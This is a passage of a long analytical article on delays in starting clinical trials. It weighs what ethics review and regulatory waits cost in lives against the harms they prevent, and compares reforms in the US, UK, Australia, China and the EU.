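| Online tracker for protocol changes | Sponsors can see when the FDA has finished its review | No |
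| Single ethics board for privately funded trials at several sites | Less repeated review | Yes |
| Faster hospital contracts | Earlier activation | HHS proposes discussions, but no requirement |

Once a trial is under way, a sponsor can often change the protocol without waiting for the FDA's response. Some sponsors wait anyway because they can't tell whether the agency has finished its review. The tracker, a web page, could save them that time.

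Under the Expedited IND pilot, which began in September, the sponsor's partner institution, such as a university hospital or a company that runs trials, reviews the sponsor's plans before the application is complete. The sponsor can also send the FDA the application one part at a time and ask for comments. In the gene therapy example, the team could submit its manufacturing data and correct any problems while the mouse studies were still running. Under the usual process, it might not learn of those problems until the pre-IND meeting or the final review.

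Sponsors in the pilot must also get their ethics review before the FDA clears the trial, ideally while the agency is reading the final application. This would save no time at hospitals whose boards already review trials early. Nguyen writes that most ethics reviews now happen after clearance, while HHS says only that "some" boards wait. Neither gives a count, so it is hard to predict how much time the requirement would save nationally.

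The FDA hopes to finish some reviews in less than 30 days. Even a 10-day review would save the sponsor less than three weeks. If better advice shortened the 380 days before the application by a third, the sponsor would save four months, so most of the possible time savings are in that earlier period.

Applications to join the pilot closed on 30 October, and the FDA aims to choose the participants by 18 December. It plans to judge the pilot by the quality of applications, the number of clinical holds and requests for information, how early problems are found, and how long trials take to start. In late October it was still working out how to measure these. The pilot's effect will be difficult to isolate, because sponsors that volunteer and find a strong partner would probably have done better than average without it. The FDA could partly correct for this by comparing them with similar applicants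 that it turned down.

### Whose delays are they?

Chew and Hauke welcomed the advice to sponsors and the earlier ethics reviews, but argued that HHS had concentrated on the regulator's part of the process and done little about contracts and site activation. The evidence from hospitals mostly supports their argument. The pilot's partner institutions may help to prepare sites, and a university hospital that advises on a trial and then runs it might agree terms sooner. But the plan doesn't require hospitals or sponsors to sign by a certain date. HHS has promised public meetings on hospital contracting, and it wants NIH's research networks to test faster methods.

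Critics also blame the industry for some of its own delays. In *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays* (Bilodeau, 2026), Francisco Beca, the chief medical officer of QuantHealth, said that faster regulation doesn't make a badly designed trial succeed scientifically. His company sells AI tools for clinical trials, so it benefits if sponsors worry about their designs. But HHS makes a similar point, citing one of its own studies in which 45% of protocol changes were somewhat or completely avoidable. Each avoidable change can require another ethics review and another budget negotiation.

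The industry's delays can't always be separated from the regulator's. A sponsor may choose to run an unnecessary animal study because the FDA never explained what was necessary. Clearer rules should remove that excuse within a few years, and sponsors that still over-prepare will then be doing so for their own reasons. Contracts are different because the FDA isn't a party to them. Sponsors and hospitals could already use a standard agreement for many drug trials without anyone's permission.

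## What the delays cost and what they protect

Starting a new drug's trial three months late can lead to thousands of deaths if the drug works and the disease is common. If the drug doesn't work, patients lose little from the delay. Reviewers can't know in advance whether a drug will work, but they do know that a careless trial can kill its volunteers.

### Counting the lives

In 2011 Simon Whitney, a doctor and lawyer, and Carl Schneider, a law professor, proposed a way to estimate how many people die because ethics rules slow research. They multiplied the number of patients a month who could have had the treatment being studied, the share of them it would have saved, the number of months the rules added, and the increase in the treatment's use after the results came out.

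The ISIS-2 trial tested aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase in people having heart attacks. It enrolled about 17,200 patients in 16 countries between 1985 and 1987. Together, the two drugs cut deaths from heart and blood vessel disease by 42% over the next five weeks.

American hospitals admitted about 760,000 heart attack patients in 1987. Roughly 31% of them, or 19,633 a month, were eligible for a clot-dissolving drug. The treatment saved about 5.6 of every 100 patients. Fewer than 1% of American heart specialists used such drugs before the trial, and 76% of eligible patients received them by 1998. Whitney and Schneider therefore put the rise in use at 75 percentage points, and they put the delay at eight months.

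19,633 × 0.056 × 8 × 0.75 ≈ 6,600 lives

The published figure was 6,538, presumably because it was calculated from unrounded numbers. The eight months came from comparing enrollment in the United States, at 12 patients a month, with enrollment in Britain, at 177. If the United States had matched Britain's 177, the trial would have finished in about 25 months instead of 33.5. Matching Britain's rate per head of population would have ended it 20 months early. The trial's own leaders assumed only six months. Using the lowest plausible value for every uncertain number gives about 3,600 American deaths, and using the highest gives about 20,500.

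### What held up ISIS-2

Those eight months were lost because the consent rules slowed enrollment at American hospitals, and none of the delay came from waiting for a committee. A British doctor only had to mention that the patient would be taking part in research, while an American patient had to sign a 1,750-word form during a heart attack. The best-known estimate of lives lost to ethics review is therefore an estimate of lives lost to a consent procedure.

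The medical ethicist David Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, replied that researchers owe patients an honest explanation whether or not a regulator demands one, so the time spent explaining shouldn't be blamed on regulation. He has a point, but the duty to explain doesn't require 1,750 words. The blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewing a later book by Whitney, describes an experiment in which people who read a short consent form scored twice as well on a comprehension test as people who read a long one. Some of the eight months probably went to giving patients a real choice and some to a form that left them less informed, but nobody has measured how much went to each.

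The formula can also be used to estimate how many people die because a trial waits for ethics review. In New South Wales in 2012, applications spent an average of 77 days in review, 45 with the committee and 32 with the researchers. Hunter calculated that a delay of that length to ISIS-2 would have led to 2,087 more deaths. But that would be true only if nothing else would have held up the trial during those 77 days. In the nine heart trials that Goyal and colleagues timed, ethics approval came after the contract at only about half the sites, by a median of 30 days. A one-month delay to ISIS-2 corresponds to about 820 deaths, and abolishing ethics review would have saved that month at only some of the hospitals.

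### Slow doctors, failed drugs and busy researchers

Whitney and Schneider described new treatments as spreading gradually, with a delay in the research pushing the whole process back. If doctors take ten years to switch, an eight-month delay moves the whole ten years back by eight months. The delay makes as many patients miss out on the treatment as it would if every doctor switched at once, but the deaths are spread over a decade. The method depends on the trial having caused the switch. If many doctors would have changed their practice anyway, the delay caused fewer deaths than the method estimates.

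A bigger problem is that ISIS-2 was unusual, as Whitney and Schneider admitted, because few trials find a large benefit in such a common disease. Hunter argued that delay causes no deaths in the many trials with negative results. That goes slightly too far, since a trial can save lives by showing that a popular treatment is harmful. Still, multiplying the ISIS-2 figure of 6,538 by the number of trials would overstate the deaths caused by delay. If one trial in 500 mattered as much as ISIS-2 and the other 499 changed nothing, a month's delay to the average trial would cause between one and two deaths.

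Hunter gave more weight to the fact that researchers work on other projects while they wait, so the total amount of research hardly falls and presumably saves about as many people. He is right about the amount of research but not about the timing. If every study in a country finishes two months late, the country still completes as many studies a year, but its doctors always learn the results two months later than they could have.

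Christie and colleagues estimated in 2007 how many deaths such a permanent lag might cause. About 36,000 Australians died of cancer each year, and improving survival saved roughly 360 more people each year than the year before. Ethics review of one cancer trial had taken about two months, or a sixth of a year, so they attributed about 60 deaths a year to the delay. This is probably too high for Australian review alone, because some of the improvement came from earlier diagnosis or better nursing, and much of the research happened in other countries.

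### The Michigan checklist

Peter Pronovost, an intensive care specialist at Johns Hopkins University, led a project in which Michigan hospitals used a checklist to prevent bloodstream infections from catheters and tracked infection rates. Johns Hopkins treated the project as exempt from full ethics review and from the consent rules. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces those rules for HHS, disagreed. In a letter to the university, OHRP (2007) found that the project was research on both patients and staff and had needed an ethics board's approval, and that Johns Hopkins had failed to ensure the consent requirements were met. By then the university had told Pronovost to suspend the project.

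The surgeon and writer Atul Gawande called the decision "bizarre and dangerous" in the *New York Times*, according to *Quest for excellence hits ethical impasse*. A critic writing for the Society of Hospital Medicine complained that Pronovost now had to get approval from 70 Michigan boards, and that some of the hospitals doubtless had no board.

OHRP answered in January 2008 that it had never stopped hospitals from using the checklist to improve care, according to *Here's how the Johns Hopkins and OHRP controversy unfolded*. Only the data collection had stopped. The legal remedy was also milder than critics implied, because federal rules let a board waive consent. The Michigan hospitals were seeking such waivers and expected approval by 1 March 2008, according to American Medical News (2008). If Johns Hopkins had classified the study correctly and asked for a waiver at the start, the halt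 might never have happened.

The pause interrupted the Pronovost team's follow-up, and Gawande reported that it also held up plans to extend the programme to New Jersey and Rhode Island. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the pause killed an unknown number of people. The team had published its main results in 2006, before OHRP ruled, so they were available throughout the pause. Any deaths would therefore most likely have come from the delay in extending the programme, in hospitals that didn't take up the published checklist on their own.

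A halt does more damage when a trial hasn't yet produced its results. In 2002 OHRP stopped a trial of how much fluid to give patients on ventilators, after the researchers had recruited 400 of the 1,000 patients they needed. Two expert panels backed the researchers, and the trial resumed after about a year. Astral Codex Ten blames the pause for thousands of deaths but gives no calculation.

### Four trials that went wrong

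The case for review begins with studies like the one at Tuskegee, whose subjects never agreed to what researchers did to them. Much of the rest of the case comes from trials in which willing volunteers died or nearly died.

In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of a rare liver disorder, died four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him an experimental gene therapy. His immune system had reacted severely to the virus that carried the gene. Investigators later found that the team had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers, and that his consent form did not mention monkeys that had died after similar treatment.

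In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old who worked at Johns Hopkins, inhaled the drug hexamethonium in a study of how the airways stay open. She died of lung failure about a month later. Doctors had reported lung damage from the drug in the 1950s. The researcher's literature search missed those reports, and the ethics board didn't press him for better evidence that inhaling it was safe.

In March 2006 six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody designed to stimulate the immune system. All six had severe inflammatory reactions within 90 minutes, and several of their organs began to fail. They survived with intensive care, but one man lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

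In January 2016 six men in Rennes, France, were taking daily doses of BIA 10-2474, a drug that acts on the body's own cannabis-like chemicals. One went to hospital on the evening of the fifth day, and the other five took their next dose the following morning. The first man died, and four of the others had neurological symptoms.

All four studies had passed ethics review, as every trial must before it can lawfully start. That alone doesn't show that review fails, because we can't tell from these four how many faults reviewers found in other studies.

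Whether review could have prevented the harm depends on when the mistake happened. In Philadelphia and Rennes, much of what went wrong came after approval, when researchers failed to pass on a warning or to act on one. Another month of committee review would not have changed that. In the other two studies, the danger was already in the plan. A reviewer could have asked what was known about inhaling hexamethonium, or why six men were to receive a new immune stimulant within about an hour. Such questions would have made review stricter, but asking them would have taken minutes and answering them perhaps a few days.

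Regulators have often responded to disasters with measures that reached beyond the study involved. After Roche's death, OHRP briefly suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins. According to Astral Codex Ten, Whitney argues that universities learned from a series of such shutdowns to protect themselves first. The blog also reports that the staff of Northwestern University's ethics board grew from two in the late 1990s to 45 by 2007. Because a university can lose its research programme over one death in a trial, but won't be punished for patients who die because a good treatment came late, it has a reason to be slower than patients would want.

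### A wait that is itself the protection

In the TGN1412 trial, staff gave the drug to six men about ten minutes apart, so all six had received it before anyone recognised the first man's reaction. If staff had waited two hours after the first dose, only one man would have become critically ill.

Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks*, researchers now normally give each new dose level of a drug to one volunteer first, sometimes alongside another who receives a placebo. They watch for reactions and review all the data before treating the rest of the group. The length of this wait depends on how the drug behaves in the body and how much is still uncertain about it. Researchers need formal approval to shorten the planned review time before raising the dose.

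This protection adds little time. The gap is often about a day, so a trial with eight dose levels would take about eight days longer, while ethics review and contracts usually take weeks or months. The delay is also strictly fixed, because even if a computer could analyse the blood tests in seconds, the doctors would still have to wait for the volunteer's body to react.

The men in Rennes needed someone to stop the dosing when the first of them fell ill, until doctors knew what was wrong with him. A one-day gap would not have saved them, because he fell ill only after several daily doses. Pink Sheet's *EMA First-In-Human Trial Proposals Focus On Dosing, Non-Clinical Data, Study Design* reported that the EMA revised its guideline after that trial. Trials in healthy volunteers should now have a rule that stops dosing immediately if even one person has a serious reaction that the drug may have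 caused.

According to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*, the experts who investigated TGN1412 for the British government also found that researchers had no access to information about earlier trials that others had halted for safety reasons. Longer review would not solve this problem, because a committee can still miss a danger that another company discovered and did not disclose.

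### Does review work?

Nobody knows how much harm ethics review prevents. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) that neither OHRP nor the FDA had ever assessed how well the boards protect people, even though official bodies had been urging them to do so since 1998.

OHRP and the FDA check whether boards follow the rules, but not often. Since 2010, OHRP has inspected fewer than 1% of the boards it oversees each year. About half of its routine inspections from 2010 to 2021 found that the board had broken a rule. The FDA inspects far more boards. The most common failings in its warning letters were poor minutes and missing written procedures, but a board that keeps good minutes can still approve a dangerous trial.

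GAO had run a more direct test in 2009, when its investigators invented a medical device and asked three commercial boards to approve a study of it. One agreed, and later closed. Three boards are too few to give a failure rate, but the method is good because it tests whether reviewers notice a danger that investigators have deliberately planted.

The benefit of review is hard to measure. When a board makes a researcher lower a dose, nobody finds out who the higher dose would have hurt. Other researchers never submit their worst ideas because they expect a refusal. The board is also only one of several safeguards, so a careful nurse may have done more than the board to keep a trial safe.

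An experiment to test whether review prevents harm would also need an impractically large number of participants. Suppose 1 in 10,000 participants would suffer avoidable serious harm without review and 1 in 20,000 with it. A standard experiment would need about 470,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably, and one group would have to join trials that nobody had reviewed. For comparison, about 38,000 people took part in the trials behind the 50 new drugs that one FDA centre approved in 2021.

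Counting injuries at each board wouldn't reliably measure how well the boards protect participants, because injuries depend partly on luck. Luke Gelinas, who chairs a board at Advarra, made this point at a meeting recorded in OHRP and FDA's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024). Someone will sometimes be hurt by chance in a trial that a good board approved, while a reckless trial approved by a bad board may injure nobody.

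The meeting was part of the government's response to GAO. Speakers discussed audits after approval, accreditation, participants' experiences and the quality of the boards' discussions. GAO then closed its recommendation as implemented, although HHS had not adopted any new measure. Research has advanced little since. *Resources to aid ethical review of clinical studies*, a 2025 literature review, found no established way to measure the quality or effectiveness of ethics committees. *A World Health Organization tool for assessing research ethics oversight systems*, from the same year, describes how to assess a committee's membership, resources and procedures, which are much easier to observe than the harm it prevents.

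There is some indirect evidence of how well ethics review protects participants. A 2009 study of the objections in ethics committees' letters found that most of the harms they caught were fairly minor, according to Hunter. Michael Wilkes and colleagues found that US boards differ in how they judge whether a study is scientifically sound (Kusterbeck, 2025, *IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit*). This matters because a badly designed trial puts people at risk and teaches doctors nothing. When researchers asked directors of ethics boards what makes a board good, the directors talked about compliance and qualified staff but did not mention protecting participants (Relias Media, *Participant protection is IRBs' mission but difficult to measure*).

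According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of Whitney's book, the stricter rules since the late 1990s probably prevent fewer than ten deaths a decade and cause tens of thousands. This is a guess, because no existing data could support the first number and the second relies on rare cases like ISIS-2. The comparison also covers only deaths, so it omits the wrong done to people who become research subjects without their knowledge but stay healthy.

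Costs are easier to count than benefits, as MPOG (2024), a network of anaesthesia researchers, noted in slides from a talk on the subject. That should make us cautious about abolishing review based on a formula. But it doesn't justify every delay, because we can often judge a particular wait without knowing what the whole system achieves.

### Which delays buy safety

A wait can protect participants only if someone might learn something during it that changes what happens to them.

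| Delay | What could change during it | Does it protect anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the first volunteer before treating the next | A harmful reaction appears | Yes |
| One careful review by people who understand the study | Reviewers find a fault in the dose, the design or the consent form | Probably, though nobody knows how often |
| Waiting for the committee's next meeting | Nothing | No |
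| Sending back a form to correct a trivial error | The form becomes consistent | Rarely |
| The same review at many hospitals | A later board notices what earlier ones missed | A little at first, then almost nothing |

A second review has some value, but each further review adds less. If one board catches a serious flaw 80% of the time and a second board is equally good and independent, the two together catch it 96% of the time. A third raises that to 99.2%, and a tenth adds almost nothing. In practice, extra boards add less than these figures suggest because boards tend to miss the same flaws.

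Hunter describes an international study whose researchers complained that an overzealous committee had hampered the work in New Zealand. He points out that it might equally have been the only committee to recognise the risks. Even if it was, separate reviews limited the good it could do, because a committee that demands a change at its own hospital protects the patients there while the trial can continue unchanged elsewhere. It would protect more people by sending its objection to a board that could change the protocol at every site.

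Hunter defends ethics review in general but wants repeated reviews removed as soon as possible. In *Burdens on research imposed by institutional review boards*, Silberman and Kahn (2011) also single out studies at several hospitals as likely to be burdened by review from many local boards. The single IRB is meant to remove that burden.

No one examines a protocol while it waits for a meeting, so a review board that met every week instead of every month could reach the same decision weeks earlier. The university would have to pay for more staff and find members willing to give more time, while most of the benefit would go to future patients elsewhere.

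## How far approval times have fallen in emergencies, abroad and after reforms

If approval times fall when someone hires more reviewers or reorders the steps, at least part of the delay was avoidable. Governments have made many such changes since the 1990s, some planned and some forced by the pandemic, and several have published approval times from before and after.

### Ten days from first draft to first patient

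In March 2020, researchers at Oxford University set up RECOVERY, a trial of existing drugs in hospital patients with COVID-19. *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team began drafting the protocol on 9 March, submitted it for ethics and regulatory approval on 13 March and enrolled the first patient on 19 March. Together, the two reviews and the opening of the first hospital took six days. On 16 June the team announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths.

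Both the ethics committee and the regulator reviewed the trial under existing law. But it skipped the queues at the committee, the regulator and the hospitals because the UK's chief medical officers had declared it a national priority, according to Oxford Population Health. The trial was also easy to approve because it used drugs with known side effects, gave patients a two-page information sheet and took most of its data from routine health records. Its first protocol was 22 pages long. BioPharma Dive reported that a later, 33-page version was less than a tenth as long as the protocol for an NIH trial of the antiviral remdesivir. Oxford's staff worked around the clock, a pace that one of the trial's leaders said they couldn't sustain.

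REMAP-CAP, an international trial in intensive care patients, also got quick approval in the UK, but approval took about three months on average in EU countries, according to *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* (Hanney, Straus and Holmes, 2022). The laws were similar, since British trial rules at the time still followed the EU's directive.

Ethics committees in several countries also reviewed COVID-19 research faster than usual. *Ethical review of COVID-19 research in the Netherlands* (IJkema, Janssens and colleagues, 2021) compared 28 COVID-19 studies with 443 ordinary ones from the same months of 2019. The median time from a complete application to a decision was 10.5 days for the COVID-19 studies and 98 days for the others. The committees' own time fell from 50 days to 8, so roughly half of the saving came from researchers answering questions faster. The committees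 worked online, formed small groups that could meet at short notice, and began reading before all the paperwork had arrived.

*A snapshot of U.S. IRB review of COVID-19 research* (Taylor, Serpico and colleagues, 2021) collected review times from 11 U.S. institutions. Full-board reviews of COVID-19 studies took an average of 15.8 days, compared with 40.3 in an earlier survey of other institutions. Expedited reviews took 15.4 days instead of 20.1, and exempt studies 10.8 instead of 11.7. The institutions had volunteered and were probably better run than most, but the larger drop for full-board reviews is plausible. Many of the institutions held extra meetings or moved COVID-19 studies to the front of the queue, which would help most where a study had to wait for a meeting.

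The gains were smaller in some places. At one ethics committee in Kyrgyzstan, the median time for expedited review fell from 15.5 working days to 9.5, while the median for regular review rose from 9.5 to 11, according to *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)*. Kenya's reviews also got faster, but its national committee gave first comments five days later than it had planned, according to *A scoping review of ethics review processes during public health emergencies*.

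About a quarter of the Dutch committee representatives said that giving pandemic studies priority had delayed other research, and amendments were delayed most. The effect was limited because the pandemic had stopped much of that research anyway.

In Britain the delays lasted longer. The UK government's *UK Clinical Research Delivery key performance indicators* (2026) show that the share of studies opening at their first site within 60 days of approval fell from 49% in 2019, before the pandemic, to 30% in 2020. It was still only 35% for studies approved in 2024, four years after RECOVERY.

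### A vaccine in 342 days

The fastest vaccine developed before COVID-19 was the mumps vaccine, which took about four years in the 1960s. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took less than a year from the day Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence to the day the FDA authorised it for emergency use.

| Stage | Dates | Days | What the time went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence to first volunteer | 11 January to 16 March 2020 | 65 | Making and testing the first batch, and FDA clearance |
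| Early trials | 16 March to 27 July | 133 | Choosing a dose, checking immune responses and safety |
| Main trial | 27 July to 30 November | 126 | Recruiting, giving two doses, waiting for infections and side effects |
| FDA review of the results | 30 November to 18 December | 18 | Checking the data and consulting outside experts |

The FDA's final review took about 5% of the time. If the agency had authorised the vaccine on the day it received the results, people could have had it 18 days sooner.

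Designing the vaccine took two days. Moderna finished making the first batch on 7 February and, after testing it, delivered it to NIH on 24 February. The FDA cleared the trial on 4 March.

Moderna recruited about 30,000 people for the main trial in 87 days. Each volunteer had the second dose four weeks after the first, and the FDA wanted at least half of them followed for two months after that. This would have taken about 88 days even if everyone had joined on the first day, so perfect recruitment could have shortened the 126 days by 38 at most. The trial also needed enough volunteers to catch COVID-19 to compare the vaccine with a placebo. The virus was spreading so fast that autumn that 196 had caught it by the final analysis. If it had been spreading more slowly, the researchers would have had to wait longer, however fast the reviewers worked.

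Most of the time saved came from running steps in parallel. NIH ran some of the animal studies during the first human trial, and Moderna prepared the large trial while the small ones were still running. The company also manufactured doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. It could afford to because the US government had committed about $2.5 billion to developing the vaccine and buying doses. Manufacturing therefore didn't delay the first injections, but it limited how many people could get one, and some American adults were not eligible until April 2021.

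Few other projects could copy all of this. Hanney and colleagues point out that the mRNA vaccines drew on years of earlier research. Also, no government will buy hundreds of millions of doses of an untested drug for a rare liver disease.

A longer approval process would probably not have caught the rarest side effects. AstraZeneca's vaccine caused a dangerous clotting disorder after roughly 15 in every million first doses in Britain. At that rate, a trial that vaccinated 20,000 people would produce 0.3 cases on average, so doctors could find the problem only after millions of people had been vaccinated.

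### Paying for more reviewers

In the early 1990s, companies that had finished their trials often waited more than two years for the FDA to decide whether they could sell a drug. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies for each application and spend the money on reviews. In return, the FDA accepted target dates for its decisions. It hired about 600 more people over the next five years. The median approval time for a standard new drug application fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to a 2002 report by the Government Accountability Office.

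The act did not let the FDA approve drugs on weaker evidence. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and colleagues concluded in 2003 that the number of staff explained the faster reviews better than the source of their pay did. More ordinary public funding could presumably have had much the same effect. These reviews come at the end of a drug's trials, so the fall in review times doesn't show that more staff would shorten the months before a first trial, when sponsors are mostly preparing data.

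Researchers disagree about whether drugs became less safe. The accountability office found that about 3.1% of new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees were withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. In 2014 Cassie Frank and colleagues estimated that about 27% of drugs approved after the act would be withdrawn or receive a serious warning within 16 years, compared with 21% of those approved before it. Faster review may not be the cause, because many drugs went on sale in Europe first before the fees, so the FDA could learn from side effects there.

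In 2008 Carpenter's team reported that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a target date were several times as likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, and the team corrected some errors but stood by its conclusion. If the team is right, the harm came from rushing to meet a date, and extra reviewers would reduce the need to rush.

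The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in the same year that earlier access to drugs under the act was worth 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn caused the loss of at most 56,000. They inferred the benefits from drug sales, which are a rough guide to health, but the harm would outweigh the benefits only if the benefits were less than half their lowest estimate.

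### When Britain ran short of reviewers

In Britain, phase 1 trial units reported longer waits for many applications after a reform that should have made approval faster. From January 2022, the drug regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), used "combined review" for all new drug trials. The sponsor sends in one application, the MHRA and an ethics committee assess it at the same time, and the sponsor gets one decision. But *Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry conference 2022* reports that many experienced assessors were leaving the agency. Phase 1 units had been used to a first response within 15 days, but two-thirds of them said that half of their 2022 applications had waited 30 days.

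The MHRA blamed its backlog on rising demand, poor applications and reduced capacity, then recruited assessors and worked to reduce it. In August 2023 it assessed 320 trial applications, up from 38 in July. From mid-July to the end of September it dealt with more than 2,400 applications and amendments, and it has met its 30-day legal limit since, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Medicines and Healthcare Products Regulatory Agency*.

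A backlog can delay every applicant even when reviewers keep up with new applications. Suppose an agency receives 100 applications a month, completes 100 a month and has 200 waiting. Each new applicant waits two months before review begins. If the agency pays temporary staff once to clear those 200, everyone who applies later avoids that wait, as long as the agency can still complete 100 a month.

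The MHRA says average approval times have fallen from 91 days to 41, but press reports differ on when the 91 days applied. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Time to approve UK clinical trials has more than halved* dates the figure to 2018, while Digital Health's *AI is helping to speed clinical trial approval times, says MHRA* puts the fall between September 2023 and August 2024. In 2018 combined review was not yet standard, while by 2023 the agency was recovering from a backlog, so if the second date is right, much of the improvement was a return to normal.

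### The 150-day target

In 2025 the British government set a target that, by March 2026, company-funded drug trials would recruit their first patient within 150 days of applying. The target allows 60 days for approval, 60 to open a site and 30 to recruit the patient, according to *Making the UK a great place to do clinical trials* from the Health Research Authority, which runs the ethics committees.

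| Trials that applied in | Median days to first patient | Share within 150 days |
|---|---|---|
| April to September 2024 | 169 | 45% |
| October 2024 to March 2025 | 157 | 46% |
| April to September 2025 | 122 | 73% |

The UK government's goal was for 95% of clinical trials to start within 150 days. In April 2026 its *government drives forward its 150 day clinical trial target* (2026) announced "Target hit", although the latest half-year figure was 73%. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Faster clinical trials bring cutting-edge treatments to patients* (2026) reported that the goal was met in the three months to March 2026, when all 24 trials started within the limit. They took an average of 100 days, down from 153 a year earlier.

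The fall is large, but the measured times understate the full delay. The count pauses while the sponsor answers the reviewers' questions, and it ends once one hospital has enrolled one patient. The figures also leave out trials in rare diseases, any trial whose sponsor said in advance that it would take longer, and gene therapies, including the one in the earlier example.

The regulator was already meeting its deadlines before the first period in the table, so most of the later improvement probably came from the hospitals. Most British trial hospitals belong to the National Health Service (NHS), which can tell them to use standard contracts and to let one hospital review a trial's price for all the others. In the United States, where hospitals are independent, Operation TrialBlazer only proposes discussions about contracts.

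Research in general has improved much less. Officially, 49% of all studies approved in October 2025 opened within 60 days, compared with 53% in 2017. The 49% may be too high, because it excludes 49 studies that had not yet opened or had not recorded an opening date. If none of those opened in time, the share was 35%. Clinical Trials Arena reports a preliminary 56% for January 2026, against a target of 90%.

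The faster start has not yet brought in more patients. *Industry clinical trial participation in the NHS falls for fifth year* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 17,618 people joined industry trials in the NHS in the latest year, the fifth fall in a row. The ABPI (2025), the drug industry's trade association, put the previous year's figure at 19,092. The ABPI complains of long gaps between the opening of a trial's first and last sites, according to *UK Trial Approvals Get Faster as Industry Enrollment Falls* (Capsul News, 2026). A trial that needs 300 patients from 20 hospitals won't finish much sooner if one hospital opens in 100 days and the other 19 take a year. A target for recruiting the first patient gives everyone a reason to concentrate on the quickest hospital.

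All of these gains came before Britain's new trial regulations took effect on 28 April 2026. The MHRA expects about one in five studies to qualify for a fast track under them, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Clinical trial applications increased by almost 10% in 2025, MHRA data show*.

### Australia: telling the regulator instead of asking

Most early trials in Australia need approval from an ethics committee but not from the drug regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration. The committee judges the science as well as the treatment of participants. The sponsor then notifies the regulator, which doesn't assess the data before the trial begins but can inspect the trial or stop it.

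Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a campaign for faster trials, wants the United States to adopt a similar scheme for most first trials of conventional drugs. She says in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that Australian sites can start dosing patients about twice as fast as American ones, but the estimate comes from informal interviews with industry leaders.

HHS says that Australian trials can begin fewer than 70 days after the sponsor submits a final protocol, with "regulatory approval" in 21 to 28 days and sites ready in 6 to 12 weeks. These figures don't quite fit together, since 12 weeks is 84 days. They may describe the specialist units that run trials in healthy volunteers, which would be quicker than an ordinary hospital. Ethics committees can still be slow when no regulator reviews the trial. Under the same scheme, reviews in New South Wales averaged 77 days in 2012,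 though that average included other kinds of research.

An American sponsor that no longer needed the FDA's clearance would skip the 30-day wait. It might save more time by not having to prepare a full trial application, though an ethics committee would still need evidence that the drug was reasonably safe. Nobody has published a good measurement of the preparation time saved.

Australia's popularity with companies isn't proof that its approvals are fast, because small companies can get back up to 43.5% of what they spend on research there through the tax system. A gene therapy that uses a modified virus may also need a separate licence from the gene technology regulator, which can take 90 working days.

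### China's two rounds of reform

In 2015 about 22,000 drug applications were waiting at China's regulator, and companies often waited more than a year for permission to start a trial. The government hired many more reviewers and raised application fees. It also ordered the sponsors of about 1,600 pending applications to check their trial data and threatened to punish anyone who had faked it, and the sponsors withdrew most of those applications. By the end of 2017 the backlog was below 4,000, partly because the regulator worked faster and partly because companies had withdrawn applications they couldn't defend.

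Since 2018 a sponsor has been able to start a trial if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days, or about 12 weeks. In September 2025 the regulator introduced a 30-working-day track for certain innovative drugs. Sponsors that use it must promise to start the trial within 12 weeks.

American officials have described these reforms imprecisely. HHS calls the Chinese wait comparable to the FDA's 30 days, but China's fast track allows 30 working days, or about six weeks, and other drugs can wait twice as long. HHS also says the 12 weeks run from the application, but the Chinese rule counts them from approval. The United States still has the shorter official time limit for the regulator's part of the process.

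China's advantage must therefore lie mostly elsewhere. HHS says Chinese companies get from early discovery to a trial application 50% to 70% faster than the rest of the world, but nearly all of that period comes before the regulator sees anything. The FDA says phase 1 trials that take "up to two years" in the United States finish in nine months in China. This compares an American maximum with what seems to be a typical Chinese figure, and it includes the time spent recruiting participants and running the trial. Lower costs, heavy public investment and large hospitals with many patients could explain much of the difference.

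### One application for the European Union

Sponsors used to apply separately in every EU country where they wanted to run a trial. Under a regulation that took effect in January 2022, they send one application through a shared website. The countries agree on a joint scientific assessment, but each separately reviews matters such as consent and the suitability of its hospitals.

The standard process takes up to 60 days if the reviewers ask no questions and up to 106 if they need more information. Of those 106 days, the sponsor has at most 22 to answer questions, and the authorities have the rest. Advanced treatments such as gene therapies can take 50 days more.

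In December 2025 the European Commission proposed cutting the 106-day limit to 75 days as part of a law to support biotechnology. A shorter limit helps only where authorities now use most of the time allowed and have the staff to work faster. It also does not apply to the hospital contracts.

### What made the difference

The table sorts the clearest before-and-after cases by the change that probably did most of the work.

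| Case | Before and after | Main cause | New law needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch ethics review in 2020 | 98 to 10.5 days | Priority over other research | No |
| US full-board review in 2020 | 40.3 to 15.8 days | Priority and extra meetings | No |
| FDA drug approval, 1993–2001 | 27 to 14 months | More reviewers | Yes, to collect the fees |
| MHRA backlog, 2023 | Over 30 days to within 30 for many applications | More reviewers | No |
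| British company trials, 2024–2026 | 169 to 100 days | Pressure on hospitals, standard contracts | No |
| Chinese trial applications, from 2015 | Often over a year to about 12 weeks | More reviewers, then a time limit | Yes, for the time limit |

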